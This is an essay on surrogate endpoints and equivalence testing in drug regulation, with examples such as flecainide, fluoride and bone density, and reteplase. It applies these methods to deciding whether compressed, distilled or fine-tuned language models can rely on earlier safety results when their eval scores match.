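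### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). The paradox occurs when, on average, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the true endpoint, yet the treatment makes the true endpoint worse. They showed that this can happen even when the surrogate satisfies the Prentice criteria or the requirement of causal necessity.

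This definition requires S to affect T, not just correlate with it. The arrhythmia trial may not be a surrogate paradox in this strict sense, because nobody has shown that eliminating extra beats by some harmless means would save lives. The beats may have been only a marker of danger, as grey hair is of age, though the distinction doesn't matter to a patient deciding whether to take flecainide.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele later described three ways in which the paradox can arise.

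**The treatment affects T by a route that bypasses S.** If torcetrapib's cholesterol changes did some good, its other effects did more harm, so in the rough equation ΔT = b · ΔS + d, the first term was positive and d was negative and larger in magnitude. In an example from Ma and colleagues, warfarin prolongs life by preventing strokes in people with a certain irregular heartbeat, but it can also cause fatal bleeding, so it may kill some patients while helping most.

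Bypass routes matter most when a developer wants S to stay the same. A hypothetical pill with all of torcetrapib's side effects but no effect on cholesterol would match a placebo on every cholesterol test. If torcetrapib's cholesterol changes did any good, this pill would be more dangerous than torcetrapib.

**A hidden trait affects both S and T.** Yin and colleagues describe a hypothetical heart drug, taken from Chen, Geng and Jia, that illustrates this with numbers. S is the heart's rhythm, and the hidden trait divides patients into two kinds, here called fragile and sturdy.

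| | Fragile (30% of patients) | Sturdy (70% of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm normal without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Rhythm normal with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Good outcome if rhythm is abnormal | 0% | 98% |
| Good outcome if rhythm is normal | 98% | 99% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a normal rhythm from 31% to 93%, but it lowers the share with a good outcome from 97.4% to 92.5%. This happens even though a normal rhythm is good for patients. If doctors could switch everyone from an abnormal rhythm to a normal one, the share with a good outcome would rise from 69% to 99%. Multiplying the two effects would wrongly predict that the drug improves outcomes by about 19 percentage points.

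The drug normalises the rhythm of nearly all the sturdy patients, who gain one percentage point from it. It also disrupts the rhythm of about a fifth of the fragile patients, who need a normal one. The average effect on S mostly reflects the sturdy patients, for whom S hardly matters.

Yin and colleagues worked out when researchers can rule out this possibility without knowing the hidden trait. They assume that the treatment acts only through S and that S and T each take two values. The paradox is then impossible if the average effect of S on T exceeds a threshold, which researchers can calculate from past patients on the old treatment and surrogate results on the new one. In the example, the effect is 30 percentage points, below the threshold of about 37, so the test correctly does not rule out the paradox. To use the test, researchers need to know the size of the causal effect of S on T,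 but they usually know only the correlation.

**A treatment can change the distribution of S in ways the average doesn't show.** Suppose the treatment works entirely through S and no hidden trait affects both S and T. Yin and colleagues show that if S takes only two values, the treatment's effect on T is exactly its effect on S multiplied by the effect of S on T, so the paradox can't occur. The paradox can still occur if S takes more than two values.

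Here is an invented example in which S has four levels and higher is always better.

| Level of S | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Without treatment, every patient has S = 1 and a 0.80 chance of a good outcome. Treatment lowers S to 0 in half the patients and raises it to 3 in the other half. The mean of S rises from 1 to 1.5, which looks like a success, but the overall chance of a good outcome falls to 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.50.

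This happens because the outcomes are unevenly spaced. Falling from level 1 to level 0 lowers the outcome by 70 percentage points, while climbing from 1 to 3 raises it by only 10. VanderWeele described this route more generally as a mismatch between the people whose surrogate improves and the people who benefit from a better surrogate. If each step up in S improved the outcome equally, the mean of S would be enough to determine the average outcome.

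Now suppose the treatment moves half the patients to 0 and half to 2. The mean of S is still 1, and the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.475. So an unchanged average doesn't by itself show that outcomes are unchanged, even when the treatment affects them only through S. Premise 1 of the argument for equivalence requires the whole distribution of S to stay the same, and here it has changed completely.

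Developers often report averages, which can hide changes in a model's answers. If graders rate answers from 0 to 3, with 0 for a dangerous answer and 1 for a dull but safe one, compression could lead the model to give more excellent answers and more dangerous ones without changing the mean rating. This problem is easy to fix, because the developer already has the individual ratings and can report how many answers received each one. Bypass routes and hidden traits are harder to deal with, since the data that would reveal them may not exist.

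### HIV and the cost of waiting

Surrogates can still be useful in medicine despite these failures. One example is viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. Untreated HIV infection typically takes about ten years to develop into AIDS, so a trial that waited for AIDS or death in recently infected people could run for most of a decade, whereas an effective drug lowers viral load within weeks. Bujkiewicz and colleagues cite studies that tested whether viral load and counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, predict progression to AIDS.

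There is also a good causal reason to trust viral load. The virus causes the disease, and HIV drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so most of their benefit has to come through lower viral load. Extra heartbeats, by contrast, were at best one of several steps on the way to sudden death. But viral load doesn't measure damage that a drug does elsewhere in the body, so researchers have to check for that separately in trials.

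Whether to approve a drug on its surrogate depends on how likely it is to work and how many deaths would follow from a wrong decision. Suppose a new drug would prevent 2,000 deaths a year if it works and cause 1,000 a year if it doesn't, and a trial that counts deaths takes three years. If the drug works, waiting for the trial leads to 6,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented. If it doesn't, approving it on its surrogate and running the trial afterwards leads to 3,000 deaths. To minimise expected deaths, a regulator should approve the drug now if it has more than a one in three chance of working. This assumes that someone actually runs the later trial and that a failed drug leaves the market at once. If failed drugs stay on sale for nine years instead of three, the threshold rises to 60%.

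Faster trials also affect which drugs companies try to develop. According to a 2015 study described by the Institute for Progress, the FDA relied on short-term surrogates for 92% of approvals in blood cancers and 53% in solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. The two groups of cancers differ in other ways, so surrogates may not explain the whole gap in investment, but companies have a reason to prefer diseases in which trials produce results before the drug's patents run out.

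### The record of accelerated approval

In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created a pathway called accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, but requires the company to run a trial to confirm the benefit. How well this works depends on the confirmatory trials and on what regulators do when a drug fails them.

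Dean, Neufeld and colleagues say in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) that many drugs with accelerated approval never reach full approval after trials with real clinical endpoints. Sometimes a drug loses its approval, as bevacizumab did for breast cancer. The FDA had allowed that use because the drug delayed tumour growth, but later studies found no effect on survival. However, the Institute for Progress reports that cancer drugs that fail to improve survival in later studies typically stay on the market, and that insurers keep paying for them.

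In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, on the basis of an especially weak surrogate. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and the FDA accepted this as reasonably likely to predict benefit. Several large trials of other treatments had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. Three of the agency's outside advisers resigned over the approval. Medicare restricted coverage of the drug, which had a list price of $56,000 a year, and the manufacturer later withdrew it.

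In 2026 a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, reviewed how surrogates are handled by agencies that decide which treatments a health system should pay for. ISPOR's *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* found that companies' submissions to these agencies seldom validated surrogates rigorously, although suitable methods were available. Over the past 20 years, about 60% of new drugs approved in the United States relied on surrogates, most of which lack strong evidence that they predict real benefit. Carelessness is part of the explanation, but the methods that the task force recommends also need good data from several randomised trials, which often don't exist when an agency has to decide, especially for rare diseases.

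Researchers are now using AI to create new surrogates. Dean and colleagues study models that predict a clinical outcome from an inexpensive measurement, such as predicting heart failure from an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). Researchers train the model on untreated patients, then compare its predictions for treated patients before and after treatment. This works only if the measurement captures the treatment's entire effect on the outcome, which nobody can test without observing outcomes in treated patients. High accuracy on untreated patients isn't evidence that it does. A model trained in 1987 on the heart recordings of untreated heart attack survivors could have learned, correctly, that those with fewer extra beats live longer, and might well have wrongly predicted that flecainide would save lives. When the assumptions are in doubt, Dean and colleagues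 propose observing the real outcome in a small number of patients and using those results to correct the predictions.

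## Why a surrogate is valid only for a class of changes

A trial of one drug can show how much the drug changed the surrogate and the outcome, but not whether the next drug will follow the same pattern. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, compares relying on a single trial to fitting a line through the origin and one other point, which is always possible. Similarly, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, point out that under mild assumptions a researcher can rescale any single variable the treatment affects until its average effect equals the effect on the outcome. Researchers therefore need many trials to tell a good surrogate from a bad one.

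### One point per trial

In 2000 Buyse, Molenberghs and three colleagues proposed treating each trial as one data point, with the treatment's effect on S (α) on one axis and its effect on T (β) on the other. Researchers fit a line to these points, and the trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that the line accounts for. A separate individual-level R² measures whether, within a trial, patients with a better S also tend to have a better T.

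The method can work on one trial if the trial has many centres. The interferon trial for eye disease had patients from 36 centres, and when Molenberghs treats each centre as a small trial, he gets a trial-level R² of 0.69, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.86. He also reports results for cancer, where S is the time a patient survives without the disease progressing and T is overall survival. The trial-level R² is 0.94 in advanced ovarian cancer and 0.57 in advanced colorectal cancer, so the same measurement is a much better surrogate in ovarian cancer.

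Some health agencies set a minimum R², but Weir and Taylor think the right level also depends on context. They describe a more practical measure, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on S that predicts a significant effect on T. Lassere and colleagues calculated a surrogate threshold effect of 7.1 mm Hg for blood pressure and stroke.

A developer with matching scores needs to know how far T can move when S doesn't. That depends on where the line crosses ΔS = 0 and how widely the points scatter around it. Even with unlimited data, knowing α leaves a fraction (1 − R²) of the variance of β across trials unexplained. If past changes had effects on T with a standard deviation of 10 points, an R² of 0.9 would leave a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If the standard deviation of the effects were only 1 point, an R² of 0.5 would leave 0.7 points, so the surrogate with the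 lower R² would give the developer better assurance.

### Why fluoride raised bone density without preventing fractures

Osteoporosis weakens bones, and doctors diagnose it by measuring bone mineral density with low-dose X-rays. Density is an attractive surrogate for fractures because fractures are rare. According to *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, a history from the Institute for Progress, a trial that counts fractures typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants and often runs for three to five years or more. A trial that measures density might need 500 to 1,000.

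In a large trial in the 1990s, fluoride increased patients' bone density but did not reduce their fractures, which damaged the case for using density as a surrogate for fractures. Later work found that fluoride changes the chemistry of bone mineral, making bone denser but more brittle. Nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that break down and rebuild bone, so IFP argues that fluoride is an exception.

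In 2013 a group of academics began the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE), supported by the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. They collected data on 160,000 patients in 52 randomised trials from about 15 companies, according to UCSF, the university of one of the study's leaders. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22 of the placebo-controlled trials, with 122,235 participants. This table shows its results for hip bone density after 24 months.

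| Outcome | Trials | Trial-level R² (95% interval) | Surrogate threshold effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures seen on X-ray | 14 | 0.73 (0.33 to 0.84) | 1.43 percentage points |
| All clinical fractures | 15 | 0.71 (0.32 to 0.83) | 2.04 percentage points |

A drug that raises bone density by at least 2.04 points more than placebo should reduce clinical fractures. The intervals for R² are still wide after decades of large trials.

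Vilaca and colleagues also conclude that the relationship holds whatever a drug's mechanism. Most of the drugs slow the breakdown of bone, and when the researchers left out the others, R² went from 0.73 to 0.78 for spinal fractures and from 0.71 to 0.65 for clinical fractures. This comparison is weak evidence, because only two of the 24-month trials tested another kind of drug, and removing two points seldom changes a fitted line much. The fact that both points lay on the line is more informative. Five such drugs had density results at 12 months. One of them, romosozumab, raised density by about 6%, more than the bone-building drugs related to parathyroid hormone, and its results still fell within the predicted range. Three small trials of the parathyroid drugs found fewer spinal fractures than predicted. There were too few of these trials to analyse separately, so the evidence that the relationship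 holds for a broad class of drugs is encouraging but limited.

None of the 22 trials tested fluoride, the known counterexample, so their R² describes a class of drugs that excludes it. Leaving fluoride out is reasonable now that researchers understand how it works, but before the fluoride trial, someone pooling "drugs that raise bone density" would have had no statistical reason to do so.

In December 2025 the FDA (2025) qualified the change in total hip density over 24 months as a surrogate for late-stage trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The announcement specifies the measurement, the patients and the phase of trial, but not the mechanism of the drug. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, warns that a drug with a new mechanism may need more evidence. He adds that the decision concerns average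 effects in trials. It doesn't establish that a patient whose density rises will avoid a fracture, and it doesn't remove the need to check safety. For example, odanacatib reduced fractures about as much as its effect on density predicted, but its manufacturer abandoned it after finding that it increased the risk of stroke.

FNIH's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update 1* (2016), an early submission to the FDA, proposed a way to exclude drugs like fluoride from the class for which bone density is a valid surrogate. Before relying on density, a company would have to show in preclinical studies that bone treated with its drug was of normal or better quality and kept the usual relation between density and strength. Fluoride would probably have failed this test, which is far cheaper than counting fractures.

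### Treating each product change as a trial

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) of Spotify applies the trial-level method to products built on language models. He asks when a team can release a change based only on offline tests ("evals"), without an A/B test, which is a randomised experiment where some users get the old version and others the new one. Each product change, such as a revised prompt or a different model, takes the place of a trial. The paper's main example is a customer support agent. The eval checks whether the agent's replies solve the customer's problem, and the outcome is whether the problem stays solved for seven days without help from a human.

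The paper distinguishes four kinds of validity that people might have in mind when they call an eval valid.

| Level | What has to be true | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge agrees with people about individual replies | Human and judge labels for the same replies |
| Cross-system | Models with higher scores are the ones people prefer | Scores and human preferences for many models |
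| Unit | Within one experiment, S captures the change's whole effect on T | S and T for the same users |
| Trial | Across many changes, the effect on S predicts the effect on T | Pairs of effects from past changes |

Developers usually validate evals at the output or cross-system level, but the decision to release a change depends on validity at the trial level. Validity at the unit level is Prentice's surrogacy condition. Schultzberg notes that teams usually can't check this condition with offline evals, because the eval scores replies while the outcome is measured on users.

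### Why unit-level and trial-level validity are independent

Schultzberg proves with a simple construction that a surrogate can capture the whole effect in every experiment and still fail to predict effects across experiments. Suppose a change affects T only through S, but the effect of an extra point of S on T differs from one change to another. The following four kinds of change are equally common.

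| Effect on S | Effect on T per point of S | Effect on T |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +½ | +1 |
| +2 | −½ | −1 |

The surrogacy condition holds exactly within every row, but a team that sees S rise by 2 points still can't tell whether T rose or fell.

Conversely, S can be a perfect surrogate at the trial level even when the surrogacy condition fails. Suppose each change adds some amount to S and the same amount to T, and each measurement also has its own independent noise. The effect on S then always equals the effect on T. But one user's S is only a noisy reading of what the change did, so knowing which version the user had helps to predict T even when S is known, which violates the condition.

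This proof is consistent with the earlier argument that if the surrogacy condition holds and the distribution of S stays the same, so does the distribution of T. The effect on S is never zero in the table. If it were, the effect on T would also be zero, however much T changed per point of S.

The surrogacy condition still has to hold, at least roughly, for the new modification. Pairs of past effects can help us judge whether it does, because they show the usual size of d, the part of ΔT that doesn't go through S. But they are evidence about the new modification only if it resembles the old ones.

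### How noise hides a good surrogate

The true effects are unknown, so teams estimate them from evals with a limited number of tasks and A/B tests with a limited number of users. Noise in these estimates makes the relationship between S and T look weaker than it is.

In the support-agent example, the true effects on S have a variance of 4 across past changes, and measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the observed variance is real. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and measurement error adds 0.09, so 50% of the observed variance is real. If the true R² is 0.6, the observed R² will be about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, which could easily lead a team to discard a useful eval.

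Schultzberg corrects for the noise by subtracting the known error variances before calculating R². This works if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but they may be correlated if a team scores the same user sessions that it uses to measure the outcome. In a simulation where the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected R² averaged 0.98 when the true R² was 0.6. Many companies also run A/B tests only on changes that already did well offline, which can inflate R² too. In one of the paper's examples, this screening makes a surrogate with a true R² of 0.6 look perfect.

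### The rule for shipping, killing or testing

With the corrected figures, and assuming that true effects follow a normal distribution, a team can estimate the chance that a change with a given eval result improves the outcome. Schultzberg's rule is to ship the change if that chance is at least 90%, drop it if the chance is at most 10%, and run an A/B test otherwise. (Teams can choose other cutoffs.) For the support agent, this means shipping changes that raise the eval score by at least 2.94 percentage points and dropping those that lower it by at least 3.02. About 14% of changes ship, 6% are dropped, and the remaining 80% still need an A/B test.

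Under the rule, a developer would never ship a change that left the eval score exactly the same. On the paper's figures, such a change has a 49% chance of failing to improve the outcome. But a developer who compresses a model to save money only wants to avoid making it worse, so the chance of improvement is the wrong criterion. The same figures imply only about a 1% chance that the change lowers the rate of solved problems by more than half a percentage point. The record of past changes can therefore support a claim of "no serious loss" well without supporting a claim of improvement at all.

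Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes in public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for its articles on randomly chosen readers. The eval was a language model's rating of how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. Shipping a change on the eval alone would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so under the rule all 183 changes needed an A/B test.

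This was the right decision given the data, but a weak relationship isn't surprising when the eval measures clarity and the outcome is clicks. The result is also limited evidence about changes to language models, since only the headlines changed.

### When the judge favours one version

Many evals use a language model as the judge. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both versions, it does little harm to the comparison because it shrinks every effect by the same factor. In the support-agent example, the judge accepts 90% of good replies and rejects 95% of bad ones, so the measured difference is 85% of the true one.

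The distortion is much worse if the judge is less accurate on one version. Suppose the new version gives good replies in 65% of cases, up from 63%. The judge passes 5% of bad replies from either version, but it recognises 90% of the old version's good replies and only 87% of the new version's, because it is less used to their style. The real improvement adds (0.90 − 0.05) × 2 = 1.7 points to the score, and the judge's extra mistakes subtract 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points, so the score falls by 0.25 points. Adding more tasks would only make the team more confident that the new version is worse.

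The same bias can make two different versions look equivalent. If the judge were 3 points *better* at recognising the new version's good replies, its scores would barely change after a real loss of 2.3 points. This could easily happen in distillation if the teacher is also the judge, because the student learns to imitate the teacher's writing and researchers have found that language models tend to favour their own. Schultzberg's remedy is to have people label a sample of replies from both versions and measure the judge's accuracy on each version.

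### Auditing changes that nobody would test

Once a team starts using the rule, it stops running A/B tests on the changes it ships, so it no longer learns whether those changes help users. The eval could stop predicting the outcome, for instance because teams start choosing changes for their effect on the score. The remaining A/B tests might still look the same as before. Schultzberg shows that data from the tested changes alone are compatible with any rate of harm among the shipped ones.

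The paper simulates a case in which large gains on the eval suddenly stop helping users. The team keeps shipping about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them fail to improve the outcome, although the rule was supposed to limit this to 10%. If the team monitors only the remaining A/B tests, it detects the problem in just 1.7% of simulations. If it also runs A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it ships, it detects the problem in 96%, typically after three or four periods. These extra tests need not delay a release, because the team can keep a small share of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one.

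A developer who reuses old safety results whenever the scores match has a similar blind spot. Only versions whose scores changed get the full specialist testing, so nobody would notice if matching scores stopped being good evidence that the old results still apply. The developer should therefore also send some matching versions for full testing, chosen at random, because people left to choose may pick the versions that are easiest to test or least likely to cause trouble.

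### One class of changes or three

The method depends on exchangeability, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. It requires the new change to be a draw from the same population as the past ones, so that the same relationship between S and T applies. For individual patients, Margueritte and colleagues state the related assumption that people with the same background and the same S have the same distribution of T in the new experiment as in the old data. This assumption failed for fluoride, because patients who took it had more fractures than expected from their bone density.

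Pooling different kinds of change can make S look like a good surrogate for T even when it isn't one for any single kind. Schultzberg gives an example with two classes of change. Within each class, the effect on S is unrelated to the effect on T, so the R² is zero. But one class has higher average effects on both, so the R² is 0.81 when a team pools them. In another simulation, one change in five follows a different pattern and this goes undetected. The estimate of the pooled R² is about right, but 26% of the shipped changes fail to improve the outcome, against a promised maximum of 10%.

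Quantizing a model to 4 bits, distilling it and fine-tuning it on a new dataset can change untested behaviour in different ways, so a developer may need to treat them as separate classes of change. One class might be enough if all three did damage mainly by making the model less capable in general, because ordinary tests would reveal most of that damage.

Quantization rounds the weights without regard to what the model is used for. Two 4-bit compressions of similar models by the same method are plausibly exchangeable, although a 2-bit compression might not belong with them. The effect of distillation depends heavily on which prompts the student learned from. A student that never saw a rephrased dangerous request may handle one quite differently from its teacher. In fine-tuning, the examples determine what the model learns, so training on hospital letters and training on conversations that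 reward flattery may have little in common beyond the procedure. It therefore seems safest to start with at least three classes, and to divide fine-tuning further by the type of data.

Data on past changes could show whether this is too cautious. Schultzberg suggests testing whether the line relating S to T has the same slope in each class. For a developer whose scores haven't changed, the scatter around the line matters more. Suppose the line is the same for all three classes and passes through zero, but the effects on T scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.2 points for quantization, 1 for distillation and 3 for fine-tuning. The test of slopes would find no difference. If the classes are equally common and the effects are normally distributed, about 5% of all modifications with unchanged scores lose more than 3 points on T. The share is 16% among fine-tuned models and practically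 zero among quantized ones.

Estimating these figures would require a record, for each class, of every modification's effect on S, its effect on T, and the error in both. Schultzberg doesn't provide one for quantization, distillation or fine-tuning. The paper's public data are the headlines, and the closest work it cites compares judged scores with business results across versions of a customer support agent. Any company that runs A/B tests on its compressed models already has some of the necessary pairs of effects for quantization. But the SABRE researchers spent years negotiating for trial results that companies already held, and AI companies may be no quicker to share theirs.

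The record would also have to be fairly long. In Schultzberg's simulations with a 5% limit, a rule based on 100 past changes exceeded the limit one time in five, and a rule based on 400 still exceeded it 6% of the time. A developer could build a record faster by using a slow test as T, such as the weeks of specialist testing, instead of waiting for outcomes among users, but the record would then support claims only about that test. Before applying it to a new version, the developer could borrow the idea from the 2016 bone submission and run a small sample of the specialist tests to see whether their usual relation with the scores still holds.

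## Equivalence within a stated margin

The case for reusing old results depends on the scores not having changed. But scores on a finite test almost always move a little, and matching scores can hide a real difference. In practice, "unchanged" has to mean "changed by less than a stated amount", and the developer needs a way to show that. Companies selling generic drugs have the same problem, and in the 1980s statisticians worked out a good method for it.

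### Why finding no difference proves little

A standard significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that two versions perform equally well. A small test seldom detects a difference even when one exists, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the versions are equivalent, though people often read it that way. Suppose compression has lowered a model's accuracy by 5 percentage points, and the developer checks with a 100-question exam on which about 14 answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A test at the usual 5% level has roughly a 27% chance of detecting the loss. The rest of the time, the developer can truthfully report "no significant difference", and with only 20 questions this would almost always be the result.

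Drug companies used to guard against this with a rule called the power approach. A company could claim equivalence if it found no significant difference and its study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that this rule can reward imprecision. In his example, the margin is 20 units and the study has about 12 subjects. The table compares the rule with the method he preferred, for two studies that observe the same difference. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.)

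| Observed difference | Standard error | Power approach | Two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | Equivalent | Equivalence not shown |
| 10 | 2 | Equivalence not shown | Equivalent |

The more precise study fails under the power approach because its precision makes a difference of 10 statistically significant, even though 10 is well inside the margin. The company would therefore have had a better chance of passing with a less precise study.

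### The two one-sided tests

Schuirmann's method reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the products differ by at least the margin, and the data have to disprove this. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the margin m before collecting data.
2. Estimate the difference D between the products, and its standard error SE.
3. Test whether the true difference is above −m. It passes at the 5% level if (D + m) / SE is at least 1.645. (This is the value for large samples. Small ones need a somewhat higher value.)
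4. Test whether the true difference is below +m, which requires (m − D) / SE to be at least 1.645.
5. Declare equivalence only if both tests pass.

This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. A true difference outside the margin can lie beyond only one end, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%. If either test fails, the developer has shown neither that the versions are equivalent nor that they differ by more than the margin.

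Suppose the compressed model scores half a point lower than the original on 1,000 questions, and 14% of the questions change between right and wrong. The standard error is about 1.2 points, and the 90% interval runs from −2.4 to +1.4. With a margin of 2 points, the model fails the equivalence test because the interval extends below −2, even though the difference is far from statistically significant. With 4,000 questions and the same difference, the interval would run from −1.5 to +0.5, and the model would pass. So "every score is within half a point" may be strong or weak evidence of equivalence, depending on the number of questions.

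### The 80 to 125% rule

To test a generic drug, a company typically gives the same volunteers the generic and the original on separate occasions and measures how much of the drug reaches their blood. The two main measurements are total exposure over time and peak concentration. For each, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's must usually lie between 80% and 125%. These limits are reciprocals (1.25 = 1 ÷ 0.8), so the result doesn't depend on which product is the numerator.

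Under this rule, the whole interval has to fit inside the limits, so the generic's measured average has to be well inside them. The rule therefore doesn't allow a generic to routinely deliver 20% less of the drug. For example, in a study with 24 volunteers where one person's exposure to the same product varies by about 20% between occasions, the interval extends about 10% either side of the estimate. The generic then passes only if its measured ratio is between about 88% and 113%.

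A 20% change in exposure matters more for some drugs than for others. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) therefore covers separate methods for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, where a small change in exposure can make the treatment fail or cause serious harm. It also covers highly variable drugs, for which an ordinary study would need a great many volunteers to get a narrow enough interval.

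### Non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test checks only that the new version is not worse than the original by more than the margin. It suits a developer who compresses a model to save money and has no need to rule out improvement. Drug companies use such tests mainly when an effective treatment already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical.

The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, to illustrate how to set the margin. Earlier trials had found that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo, and by at least 2.1 after allowing for chance. The FDA decided that a replacement had to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit. The evidence therefore had to rule out a mortality with reteplase more than 1.05 points higher than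 with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

A new drug can be worse than the old one by a statistically significant amount and still pass a non-inferiority test, if the loss is smaller than the margin. The FDA therefore says that a successful non-inferiority trial will rarely show that two drugs are equivalent.

Enrolling more patients can't show whether two drugs perform alike because both work or because neither does. If the patients in a trial have an illness that streptokinase can't help, a useless drug will look as good as streptokinase. Poor adherence and careless measurement also make drugs look alike, so sloppiness that would make an ordinary trial fail can help a non-inferiority trial succeed. The FDA therefore wants evidence that the trial could have detected a difference if there had been one.

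Developers should want the same evidence about their tests. If both versions refuse every request on a refusal test, they are equivalent on it within any margin, but the test may be too easy. The developer can check this by running the test on a deliberately damaged model, such as one compressed much further. If that model also passes, the original result is weak evidence about the effects of the compression the developer wants to release.

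### Flips and the number of test items

Two models can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six ways of quantizing models on seven tests and counted flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

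Compression corrects about as many answers as it spoils, even though a four-option question has three wrong options. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap for a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model averaged 76 percentage points when the model was right and 43 points when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the model's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones, and some of the changed wrong answers became correct.

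The share of items that flip is called churn, and it determines how large an equivalence test has to be. Score each item −1 if compression spoils the answer, +1 if it corrects it and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the change in accuracy. If the true change is zero, the variance of one item's score equals the churn, so the standard error with n items is √(churn / n). Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses this to calculate the number of items a developer needs:

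n = (1.6449 + 0.8416)² × churn / margin²

The number 1.6449 is the threshold for each one-sided test, and 0.8416 gives an 80% chance of passing it. The square of their sum is about 6.183. Typical churn on MMLU is 14%, so a margin of 2 points requires 6.183 × 0.14 / 0.02² ≈ 2,164 items. Halving the margin to 1 point requires four times as many, or 8,656.

These numbers are minimums, because the 80% is the chance of passing one of the two tests and a developer has to pass both. If the models are truly equal, 2,164 items give only about a 60% chance of passing both. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,998 items, calculated by replacing 0.8416 with 1.2816. If compression has lowered the model's true score by 1 point, only 1 point of a 2-point margin remains, and the developer again needs about 8,656 items for an 80% chance of passing.

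Running both versions on the same questions greatly reduces the number of items needed, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add no noise. By the same formula, giving each version a different random set of questions would require 7,727 items per version instead of 2,164. Harder tests don't necessarily need more items. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is harder for these models than MMLU, but its typical churn is under 5%, and Singh calculates that 749 items are enough.

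Flips can also come from the testing setup. In a small study of one model with 1.5 billion weights, Singh kept the model fixed and changed only how the testing software ran or scored it. This produced between 0.84 and 1.59 times as much churn as quantization did. Using a different rule to extract the final answer from the same text raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 23.2% to 56.6%. A developer therefore has to test both versions with the same software and settings.

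### Choosing a margin

A statistical test can show whether a difference is smaller than 2 points, but not whether a 2-point difference matters. Schuirmann insisted that experts in medicine and drug formulation should set the margin, "not … the statistician!" For a language model, people who know what users do with the answers should set the margin.

The FDA's method for reteplase suggests one upper limit on the margin. Suppose the reference model is 3 points more accurate than a cheaper model that users could have instead. A margin of 3 points would allow compression to remove the whole advantage, while a margin of 1.5 points would preserve half of it. But preserving a fraction isn't enough to justify a margin when the advantage is large. If the reference were 40 points better, preserving half would allow a loss of 20 points, and few users would call that equivalence. The European Medicines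 Agency (EMA) makes this point about drugs in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025).

The EMA also objects to setting a margin by what is achievable. It says a company that can't afford a trial large enough for the margin patients need should admit that it can't demonstrate the result. Singh is more lenient and lets a developer with too few test items widen the margin, as long as the report states the margin used. This is honest, but it makes the standard for equivalence depend on the testing budget. The EMA's rule seems better when someone else will rely on the certificate, because a reader who sees "equivalent" may not check whether the margin was 2 points or 6.

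### Why a rare harm needs its own margin

Suppose the reference model gives dangerous help in 1 out of every 10,000 conversations. With a margin of 2 percentage points, which might be reasonable for exam accuracy, the compressed model could do so in almost 201 out of 10,000 and still be certified as equivalent. At a million conversations a day, that would be nearly 20,000 more dangerous answers daily.

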